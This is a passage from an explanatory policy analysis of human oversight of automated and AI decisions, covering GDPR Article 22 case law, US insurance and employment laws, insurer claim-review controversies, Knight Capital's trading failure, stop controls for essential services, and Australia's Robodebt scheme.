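An AI-written draft can also influence an officer's memory, as a lineup can influence a witness's. An officer who reads a fluent draft before writing his own account may adopt its mistakes, and prosecutors often rely on the report when deciding whether to charge someone. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires a report to disclose that AI wrote all or part of it and to name the program. The officer must sign a statement that he has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The department must keep the first draft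 for as long as the final report and record which footage the program used. A defence lawyer could then check the draft against the footage and see what the officer changed in the final report. If the officer changed nothing, however, the draft would not show whether he had read it carefully.

### Armed robots

In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted to let police use robots carrying explosives to kill people in extreme circumstances. Police argued that a robot could stop a gunman without exposing officers to fire. Dallas police had used such a robot in 2016 to kill a man who had shot five officers dead. A week after the vote, following protests, the supervisors reversed the policy and sent the question back to a committee.

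These robots were remote-controlled, and senior officers would have had to authorise their use, so the policy would not have delegated the decision to kill to AI. Many of the objections were about how easily police might use a weapon that put no officers in danger, and requiring a human in the loop would not have addressed that concern.

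## Solely automated decisions in insurance, credit and work

In the European Union, the main limit on automating decisions about loans, jobs and insurance is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, explains that the article protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. This puts the dignity argument into law. The United States has no general federal equivalent, but some states require a specified kind of person, such as a doctor, to make particular decisions.

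### The elements of Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to a decision about an individual. Recital 71 gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A bank that uses software to forecast losses across all its borrowers has not yet made a decision about any of them.

For the article to apply, the decision must also rest solely on automated processing. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a company can't escape the article by having a clerk click "confirm", even though a literal reading would allow it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

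Finally, the effect must be legal or similarly significant. Dismissal has a legal effect because it ends a contract, and refusing a loan can be similarly significant. *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, guidance from the British data protection regulator (ICO), gives marketing as a contrast. A shop that profiles a customer to choose which advertisements to send has made a decision about her, but the article restricts that decision only if its effect on her is serious enough.

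A decision that meets all these conditions may still be lawful. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a company may automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if EU or national law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the outcome.

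The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including health data. A company may base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The insurer in the invented hip case therefore could not rely on its contract with the patient.

A special provision in German law lets insurers automate a decision that grants the customer's request, or one that applies binding fee schedules for medical treatment. If an insurer applying a fee schedule does not pay in full, the customer can ask for human intervention. A German insurer could let software approve a patient's claim for three more weeks of rehabilitation, but apparently could not let it refuse the claim without her explicit consent, because whether she needs the treatment is not a question about fees.

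### When a credit score is the decision

The leading case on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) usually known as SCHUFA. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, identified as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method, but refused to say how much weight it gave each piece of information, claiming this was a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

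If the court had accepted this, Article 22 might not have protected anyone in OQ's position. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically but claimed it made no decision, while the lender that made the decision could say an employee had taken part. OQ would also have had trouble getting an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody affected has objected. In the five steps of a decision, recommending can count as choosing if the person who formally chooses nearly always follows the recommendation.

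Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling relied on the German court's description of the facts, in which a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Another agency could dispute that this is true of its own customers. The judges set no threshold, so it is unclear whether a lender that overrides one low score in five still draws strongly on the rest. The test also concerns the score's influence on the decision rather than the quality of the human review, so a loan officer who examines every file and usually agrees with an accurate score may be hard to tell from one who never opens the files.

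Under the ruling, a credit agency may need its own exception. It usually has no contract with the applicant, so it would need consent or a law that authorises scoring. The German court doubted that Germany's existing law was good enough, and the CJEU left that question to that court.

### The Amsterdam drivers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the human reviewer's role more directly. Uber, the ride-hailing company, had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. Uber said that specialist staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. But the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualified the staff to judge the cases, and the staff had not spoken to the drivers first.

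Uber had to supply the evidence, which mattered because the drivers could not have known what happened inside its offices. The court ordered Uber to explain the decisions. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not done so adequately for two of the drivers and held it liable for €584,000 in penalties, which had built up daily.

The EU has since adopted a stricter rule for this kind of work. Its Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account. The requirement applies even if the worker consents to an automated decision, and it also covers the self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

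### What a company must explain

A person who wants to contest an automated decision needs to know how the company reached it. The GDPR gives a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the CJEU clarified this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check found that she could not afford it.

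The court held that the credit agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough. The agency could acceptably tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. In the hip case, the insurer might tell the patient that its model would have approved the claim if her file had recorded that she could not climb stairs. If she can't climb stairs, she would then know what to correct in her file.

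An agency that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's rights. National law cannot impose a general rule denying access to trade secrets. This makes it harder for agencies to refuse outright, as SCHUFA did, but a customer with a €10 contract may not think the dispute is worth the effort.

### Britain loosens the rule and the EU considers it

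Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on solely automated decisions. According to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A British bank can now automate a loan refusal on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. It must tell applicants about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. A rule close to the old prohibition still applies to sensitive data, so an insurer that uses medical records gains much less freedom.

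The British text is clearer about token reviewers. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what qualifies. British companies can often automate decisions openly, so they have less reason to pretend that a person decided. But applicants lose the protection of a general ban and depend more on knowing and using their rights.

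The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objected that automation could become lawful simply because a company had designed its service around it. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of campaign groups. Some businesses welcomed the proposal because the meaning of "necessary" is uncertain. If the word meant "impossible without software", an online lender could rarely use the contract exception.

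The change has run into opposition from member states. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text in the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to have dropped it. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reported that the Council approved its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, before the European Parliament had adopted one. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists the main changes the Council wants to the GDPR, and Article 22 is not among them. The existing article remains in force, though negotiators could still revive the amendment.

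### Duties under the AI Act

A company can avoid Article 22 by giving a person a real part in the decision, but this does not exempt it from the EU's AI Act, which classifies systems by their use. High-risk uses include recruiting staff, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring workers' performance. They also include assessing a person's creditworthiness and, for life and health insurance, assessing risks and setting prices.

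From December 2027, companies that use these systems must monitor their performance, keep their logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee them. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before introducing such a system. Lenders, and insurers that use AI for pricing, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. People who receive a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so it could help a job applicant whom a manager rejected on the software's advice.

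The insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing but does not mention claims. The model used to refuse the hip patient more rehabilitation is therefore probably not high-risk if a private insurer runs it, although software that a public authority uses to decide on healthcare benefits would be. The patient would then have to rely on the GDPR and ordinary insurance law.

### Leaving medical refusals to doctors

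California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software to review whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide that care is not necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

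The law therefore regulates what the reviewer does as well as who signs. The software must use the patient's own clinical information and may not rely solely on group data, and state regulators can inspect it. Insurers can apparently still use software to approve care, as in Germany.

SB 1120 does not cover everyone in California. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, and federal rules govern Medicare Advantage, private plans that serve mainly people over 65. The Medicare Advantage rules have required similar review of individual cases since 2024. In 2026 California extended the principle from insurers to hospitals and clinics with AB 1979, which bars them from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

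### 1.2 seconds a case

A rule that reserves a decision for a doctor can fail even when a doctor signs every refusal. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica described PxDx, a system used by Cigna, a large American health insurer. The software flagged claims for tests and procedures that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and Cigna's doctors signed the refusals in batches. According to internal records, they refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting fifty refusals took ten seconds.

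At that rate, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 refusals. They could not have read the patients' files in that time, and the arrangement did not require them to.

Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software that matched codes and did not use AI. It said the process covered low-cost tests and procedures, sped up payment to doctors, and did not deny anyone care because the patients had already received it. The last point distinguishes PxDx from the hip case, though the patient may still receive the bill. ProPublica reported that one man owed $350 for a blood test his doctor had ordered because she suspected a vitamin deficiency.

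SB 1120 covers "other software tools" as well as AI, so it makes little difference to the patient whether PxDx counts as AI. The law also applies to reviews after treatment. A doctor who never opened the file could not have considered the patient's history, so this practice would almost certainly break the law if Cigna used it today for decisions on medical necessity. Cigna could argue that a mismatch of codes is a billing question, not one of medical necessity. In 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a proposed class action over PxDx proceed, without deciding whether the patients were right.

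### The nH Predict lawsuit

The dispute over UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns care that patients were still receiving. Its subsidiary naviHealth used software called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with past patients. In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, in a case now known as *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*.

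They allege that UnitedHealth used the predictions in place of doctors' judgment to cut off payment for nursing care in its Medicare Advantage plans, and that it pressed employees to keep patients' stays close to the predicted length. The medical news outlet STAT had earlier reported a target of within 1% of that length. UnitedHealth denies that the software decides coverage. It says the tool helps staff and families plan care, and that physicians make the coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria.

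In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, mainly because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue because UnitedHealth's policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The patients may therefore be able to enforce the company's promise of a human decision where a state law would not have helped them. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on whether the allegations are true.

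The lawsuit's most quoted claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base this on the share of refusals reversed on appeal, but they also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If 1,000 patients receive refusals and two appeal, those two results are almost no evidence about the other 998. High reversal rates are also common across Medicare Advantage. KFF, a health research organisation, found that in 2023 patients appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval, and insurers wholly or partly reversed about 82% of the refusals that were appealed.

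Stronger evidence of a change came from a US Senate subcommittee, which found in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of the process. This does not show that nH Predict caused the increase, and some of the additional refusals may have been correct. Establishing how often a doctor disagreed with the prediction, and what happened next, would require the patients' files and a record of what each reviewer read.

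### Firing by software in California

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. Many employers will have to consider it, since 90% of American managers in an OECD survey said they had at least one automated management tool in place, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) takes effect on 1 July 2027. It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must notify a dismissed employee that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the output. On request, it must also describe the employee's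 data that the system used.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and reports that an employee is often absent. If a reviewer opens the employee's file and sees that she was on protected leave, the employer cannot use the report against her.

The table compares the new law with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), a broader bill that Newsom had vetoed a year earlier.

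| Subject | Vetoed bill (2025) | SB 947 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions that need a human reviewer | Discipline, dismissal and closing a worker's account | Discipline and dismissal |
| Notice before use | To workers, and to job applicants | None |
| The reviewer's task | Review the output and gather other relevant information, if any | Corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other information |
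| If the reviewer finds the output wrong | No specific rule | The employer may not use it |
| Customer ratings | May not be the only or main input | No rule |
| Access to data | A copy of the worker's last 12 months of data | A description of the data |

The new law is stronger than the vetoed bill in one respect, because it specifies what happens when the reviewer disagrees with the software, but it lets the reviewer rely on the same data. Suppose a faulty scanner fails to record half of a warehouse worker's parcels, and the software recommends firing her for being slow. A manager who checks the recommendation against the scanner's log will find they match. He would discover the mistake only if he asked her supervisor or counted the parcels, which the law permits but does not require.

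The exclusion of contractors may matter more. California generally treats Uber's drivers as contractors, so drivers there would lack the protection that the Amsterdam drivers won. The law also does not cover hiring, and unions can waive its protections in a collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management in other ways.

If an employer is shown to have used software in the decision, it must prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. As in Amsterdam, this is useful because the employer holds the records. Enforcement is otherwise modest. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can act, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. An employer that unlawfully dismissed 100 people would owe $50,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation, though a court could also award punitive damages and legal fees. The successive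 versions of the bill summarised in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a provision letting workers themselves sue for damages.

California's privacy regulations will partly fill the gaps from January 2027, when they give people rights over technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions, including hiring and lending. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result.

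### What remains of Colorado's AI Act

In 2024, Colorado passed the broadest American law on such decisions. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI that played a substantial part in decisions on jobs, loans, insurance and other important services. Companies also had to assess the system's effects, explain adverse decisions, and let people appeal to a human reviewer where this was technically feasible.

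The law never took effect in that form. After businesses complained about the cost of compliance, legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law due to start in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the required impact assessments but keeps notices, explanations, a chance to correct wrong data, and human review after an adverse decision. Its remaining protections are mostly rights that people can use after a refusal, much like those in the new British rules.

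### Cost, delay and inconsistent people

Businesses object that these rules make decisions more expensive. Before the 2025 veto, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce warned that covering contractors would add burdens for smaller firms, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. Newsom objected that the bill placed notice requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", as Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. He also thought its limit on customer ratings could stop companies from rewarding good workers.

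The Cigna figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of review. If its doctors had spent one minute on each of the 300,000 claims, the work would have taken 5,000 hours, or about 15 doctors working full time for the two months. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is a little over $3 per claim. Ten minutes would cost about $33. An insurer can reasonably object to paying $33 to review a claim for a $40 test, but hardly for three weeks of rehabilitation. A sensible rule could therefore allow quicker checks for small bills, as long as patients could easily appeal.

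Automation saves time. Fuster and colleagues (2019) found that American mortgage lenders with largely online processes handled applications about 20% faster than others, without more defaults. But a rule that requires a person to decide only refusals need not delay anyone the software would approve. American health insurers have promised that in 2027 they will answer in real time at least 80% of electronic requests for advance approval that are approved and include the necessary clinical documents. The delay falls on people the software would have refused, and many of them would presumably accept a few days' wait for a chance of a different answer.

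The strongest objection is that human decisions are inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe a test at an insurance company in which underwriters set premiums for the same cases. Two underwriters typically differed by 55%, whereas executives had expected about 10%. A customer's premium therefore depended heavily on which underwriter handled the case. Software would at least give identical applicants the same price.

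That result supports using software for pricing, where a consistent rule is clearly useful and an error costs money. It is weaker support for automating refusals of care, because a model can just as consistently refuse every patient with an unusual complication. In the European hiring experiment, the professionals who could override the software had no extra information, so a mandatory review would mostly have added their own inconsistency. The hip patient's doctor, however, can phone the hospital and find out what the file left out. Whether her review is worthwhile depends largely on whether the insurer gives her time to call.

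## Automated systems inside essential services, and why they are hard to stop

Some decisions in essential services have to be made faster than a person can approve them. When a fallen tree short-circuits a high-voltage line, protective relays detect the fault and open circuit breakers, typically within about a tenth of a second, before the current destroys equipment. If a grid loses too much generation at once, other relays cut off some customers so that the rest keep their power. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike and the loss of two large generators, relays in Britain disconnected about 1.1 million customers before any engineer could have intervened. Network companies had chosen beforehand which areas would lose power first.

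People control such systems mainly through safeguards they set up in advance. They set boundaries that the machine cannot cross by itself, such as a cap on the size of a trading program's orders. They install a stop control that halts the system when someone presses it or when a reading passes a limit. They also keep a manual fallback, which is the staff, skills and equipment needed to run the service without the automated system. Boundaries matter most where the machine acts in milliseconds, because nobody may reach the stop control in time. A service that has to continue after the machine stops depends most on its manual fallback.

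### Boundaries and stop controls in securities trading

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its "market access rule", Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that these brokers need controls designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier orders. The rule does not require a person to approve any order, but the broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

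EU rules that have applied since January 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. To make this workable, a firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Because cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, the firm must also set limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages its systems send. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

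### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it had no working boundary and no plan for stopping. Its software was ordinary automation, not AI. One program, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's order describes how it failed:

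1. The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter told this function to stop once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test the old function again.
2. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work.
3. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and started the old function, which now had no way of knowing when to stop.

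The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute and nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to any automatic control. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic stop tied to the limit would have cut the router off almost at once.

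Knight instead had people watching, or "humans on the loop" in the terms used for weapons. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but could not interpret what they saw. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the opening, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name, but Knight had not designed these messages as warnings and staff generally did not read them.

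Knight also had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function there too. A stop control is therefore of little use unless staff know beforehand what to stop and who may order it. Cancelling Knight's orders once under the EU rule would probably have achieved little, because the router was continuously replacing them and somebody had to disconnect it.

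The market access rule was already in force, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. They had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that these worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data in the live market, and it had fixed only that fault. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

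Stopping Knight's router would have done the public very little harm, because investors could send their orders to other brokers. But a city usually has only one electricity network and one water supply, so its residents can't switch to another.

### AI in control rooms

On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published guidance for operators of essential services. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) concerns the computers that run physical equipment such as dams, pumps and generators. It describes predictive models as the usual form of AI close to the machinery, where they may spot early signs of a fault or recommend maintenance. Language models mostly help with office work, and the agencies advise that these models "almost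 certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

The agencies want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. Where AI changes how equipment runs, they recommend safe operating bounds, readings from separate sensors, and thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. Operators should also negotiate with suppliers for the ability to switch AI features off, and ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud, because otherwise the supplier may control whether the AI can be stopped.

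This advice is sensible but voluntary. Binding duties in the EU will come from the AI Act, which classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals define a safety component as one that protects people, property or the infrastructure itself but isn't needed for the service to function. Their examples are software that monitors water pressure and fire alarm controls in data centres. Software that saves money by choosing which power stations to run may therefore fall outside the high-risk category, even though a fault in it could contribute to a blackout.

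From December 2027, the Act requires an operator that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous to suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways for providers to make systems robust, but it does not require a water company, for example, to keep enough trained staff to run the pumps without the software. The company could therefore be required to suspend a system when it has no safe way to do so.

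### How much autonomy banks report

Finance has better figures than most sectors. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published their latest AI survey on 26 October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms were using AI. Of the 105 that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned uses.

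The 2% figure is only partly reassuring. It is a share of firms, and the ten largest users among the respondents ran 43% of all the AI systems and 62% of the most important ones, so autonomy at one of those firms could affect a large number of customers. The figure also covers only agents, so it could miss older automation that runs without human approval, such as a router like Knight's. Firms that describe their agents as supporting human decisions have not shown how often the humans disagree with the agents.

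The previous survey, in 2024, also reported 2%, but that was the share of AI uses, not firms, that were fully autonomous, so the two surveys can't show whether autonomy has grown. Another 24% of uses were semi-autonomous, and 55% involved some automated decision-making, according to Tech Monitor. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to members of Parliament from earlier in 2026, the Bank of England said it expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deploy more advanced AI.

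### Why a stop order loses its force

A regulator that finds a fault in a new system can refuse to let it start. Once the system runs a service that people need, stopping it may hurt them more than the fault does. The operator knows this and can delay repairs, expecting that nobody will dare to turn the system off.

The people who could once do the work also leave or get out of practice. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this among 19 experienced doctors in Poland. Before their clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations. A few months after it was introduced, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, and other changes at the clinics may explain part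 of the drop, but it suggests that skill can fade within months.

A service can survive losing its computers if its staff still know how to run it without them. In December 2015 hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within about six hours by sending workers to the substations to close the breakers by hand. They could do this because their equipment still had manual controls and their staff knew how to use them. A more modern network might have taken longer to recover.

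Many organisations also buy from the same few suppliers. In the 2026 British survey, outside suppliers provided 39% of AI systems and 53% of the most important ones. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the outside share of AI uses at a third. Lewis Silkin adds that the three largest cloud providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported, and the three largest model providers for 54%. A regulator might be willing to make one bank stop using a faulty model, but it would hesitate if half the country's banks used that model and had to stop on the same day.

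Concentration also makes failures larger. On 19 July 2024, in a failure that did not involve AI, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time.

Sometimes it isn't clear which system to stop, because the decision is spread over several that affect one another. In the British power cut of 2019, electricity was back within 45 minutes, but disruption on the railways lasted for hours. The dip in the grid's frequency had caused some commuter trains to shut themselves down, and drivers could not restart all of them without a visiting technician. The relays that had cut off customers were not faulty. Financial markets may develop similar problems if many trading agents react to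 the same signal in the same way. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is running simulations of such "herding". If the market collapsed because many agents had each sold for a defensible reason, a regulator would have no single faulty program to switch off.

Regulators also buy AI from the suppliers used by the firms they oversee. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of financial firms and 48% of financial regulators in its international survey used models from OpenAI. National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA wants to become an "agentic regulator" and is building one agent to help supervise about 9,000 small firms that report their trades. If a regulator's software ran on the same model as a bank's, it might miss the bank's error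 for the same reason the bank did. An order to stop using that model would also disrupt the regulator's own work. There is no evidence so far that sharing a supplier has made any regulator more lenient, and a quarter of the regulators in the Cambridge survey used no such models.

### Comparing the harm of stopping with the harm of waiting

Suppose a city's ambulance service uses software to decide which ambulance goes where, and a fault makes ambulances dangerously late for six patients a day. A replacement would take 60 days to install, and until then staff would have to dispatch ambulances using telephones, maps and paper. If they have never done this, ambulances would be dangerously late for 50 patients a day.

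Switching the software off would then harm 3,000 patients over the 60 days, while leaving it on would harm 360. The regulator should leave it on and insist on the replacement. But the operator might promise a replacement and never install it. Let h be the daily harm with the faulty system on, m the daily harm under manual working, R the number of days the replacement takes, and T the number of days the fault would otherwise last. Switching off does less harm if

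mR < hT

In this case, turning the software off would make sense only if the fault were going to last more than 500 days (T > 500), so the operator can safely ignore a threat to turn it off next month. The table shows how practice changes this, again with invented figures.

| State of the manual fallback | Patients harmed per day on manual working | Patients harmed over 60 days | Switching off does less harm if the fault would otherwise last |
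|---|---|---|---|
| Staff have never practised | 50 | 3,000 | More than 500 days |
| Staff practise twice a year | 9 | 540 | More than 90 days |
| Staff practise every month | 5 | 300 | More than 50 days |

With monthly practice, the regulator can order the shutdown immediately, because the fault would otherwise last at least the 60 days that the replacement takes. With practice twice a year, the operator can still hope for some delay, but it knows that the regulator has good reason to act if the delay looks likely to exceed three months. Ideally, the threat of an order is enough and nobody has to switch anything off. The operator believes the threat because the city could cope with a shutdown.

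London's ambulance service introduced computerised dispatch on 26 October 1992, and the system soon ran into serious trouble. When it failed completely on 4 November, staff went back to paper, which they had been using until a few days before. If the system had failed ten years later, many of them would presumably not have known how to dispatch ambulances on paper.

Real regulators don't know m and usually have to ask the operator, which has a strong incentive to exaggerate it. A drill would let them measure it instead. The calculation also leaves out politics. People will blame an official who orders a shutdown for every late ambulance that follows, but few will blame her for the six a day that a fault was already causing.

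### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which recovered supposed welfare overpayments, ran for years although the government could have stopped it without interrupting anyone's benefits. The software was simple automation, not AI. It did little more than divide a person's annual income from tax records by 26 to get a fortnightly average, then compare this with what the person had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink. If the figures differed, the person had to prove the original report was right, often with payslips that were several years old. Otherwise the agency could raise a debt based on the average.

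Averaging went wrong for anyone whose income varied. Suppose a student received benefits for half the year, when she earned nothing, and then worked for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. The software spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, which put A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits. It then treated her as having hidden her earnings. Under Australian law her entitlement depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight, so an average could not by itself prove a debt.

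In late 2014, the social services department's own lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The government went ahead with a pilot in 2015 and put the system online in 2016. Staff had previously examined about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand. By the end of 2016, the agency was starting up to 20,000 cases a week.

In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that one such debt had no legal basis, and made similar rulings later that year. The department did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish the rulings, and each applied only to one person's debt, so the agency could keep raising debts against everyone else. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, criticised the scheme's fairness in April 2017 but did not find it unlawful. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

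A court case finally stopped it. Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, helped Madeleine Masterton sue in February 2019. The agency recalculated her debt as zero, which removed most of the reason for a judgment, so the lawyers brought a second case for Deanna Amato. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions, advised that the averaging was unlawful. On 19 November 2019 the government said it would stop raising debts based on averages alone, and eight days later the Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid with the government's consent.

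By then the government had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it, according to the judge who approved a later class action settlement. In July 2023, the royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

None of the difficulties of stopping an essential service applied here. Centrelink could have ended the scheme and gone on paying benefits as usual, without installing another system or relearning any skill. But the government had already counted the expected savings in its budget, and the people who could have ended the scheme had promised those savings. A good manual fallback would not have helped. It might have helped to require an agency that loses a case on a point affecting thousands of others to either appeal or suspend all the similar cases. That would probably have put the question before a court in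 2017, more than two years earlier.

### Drills, exit plans and staged withdrawal

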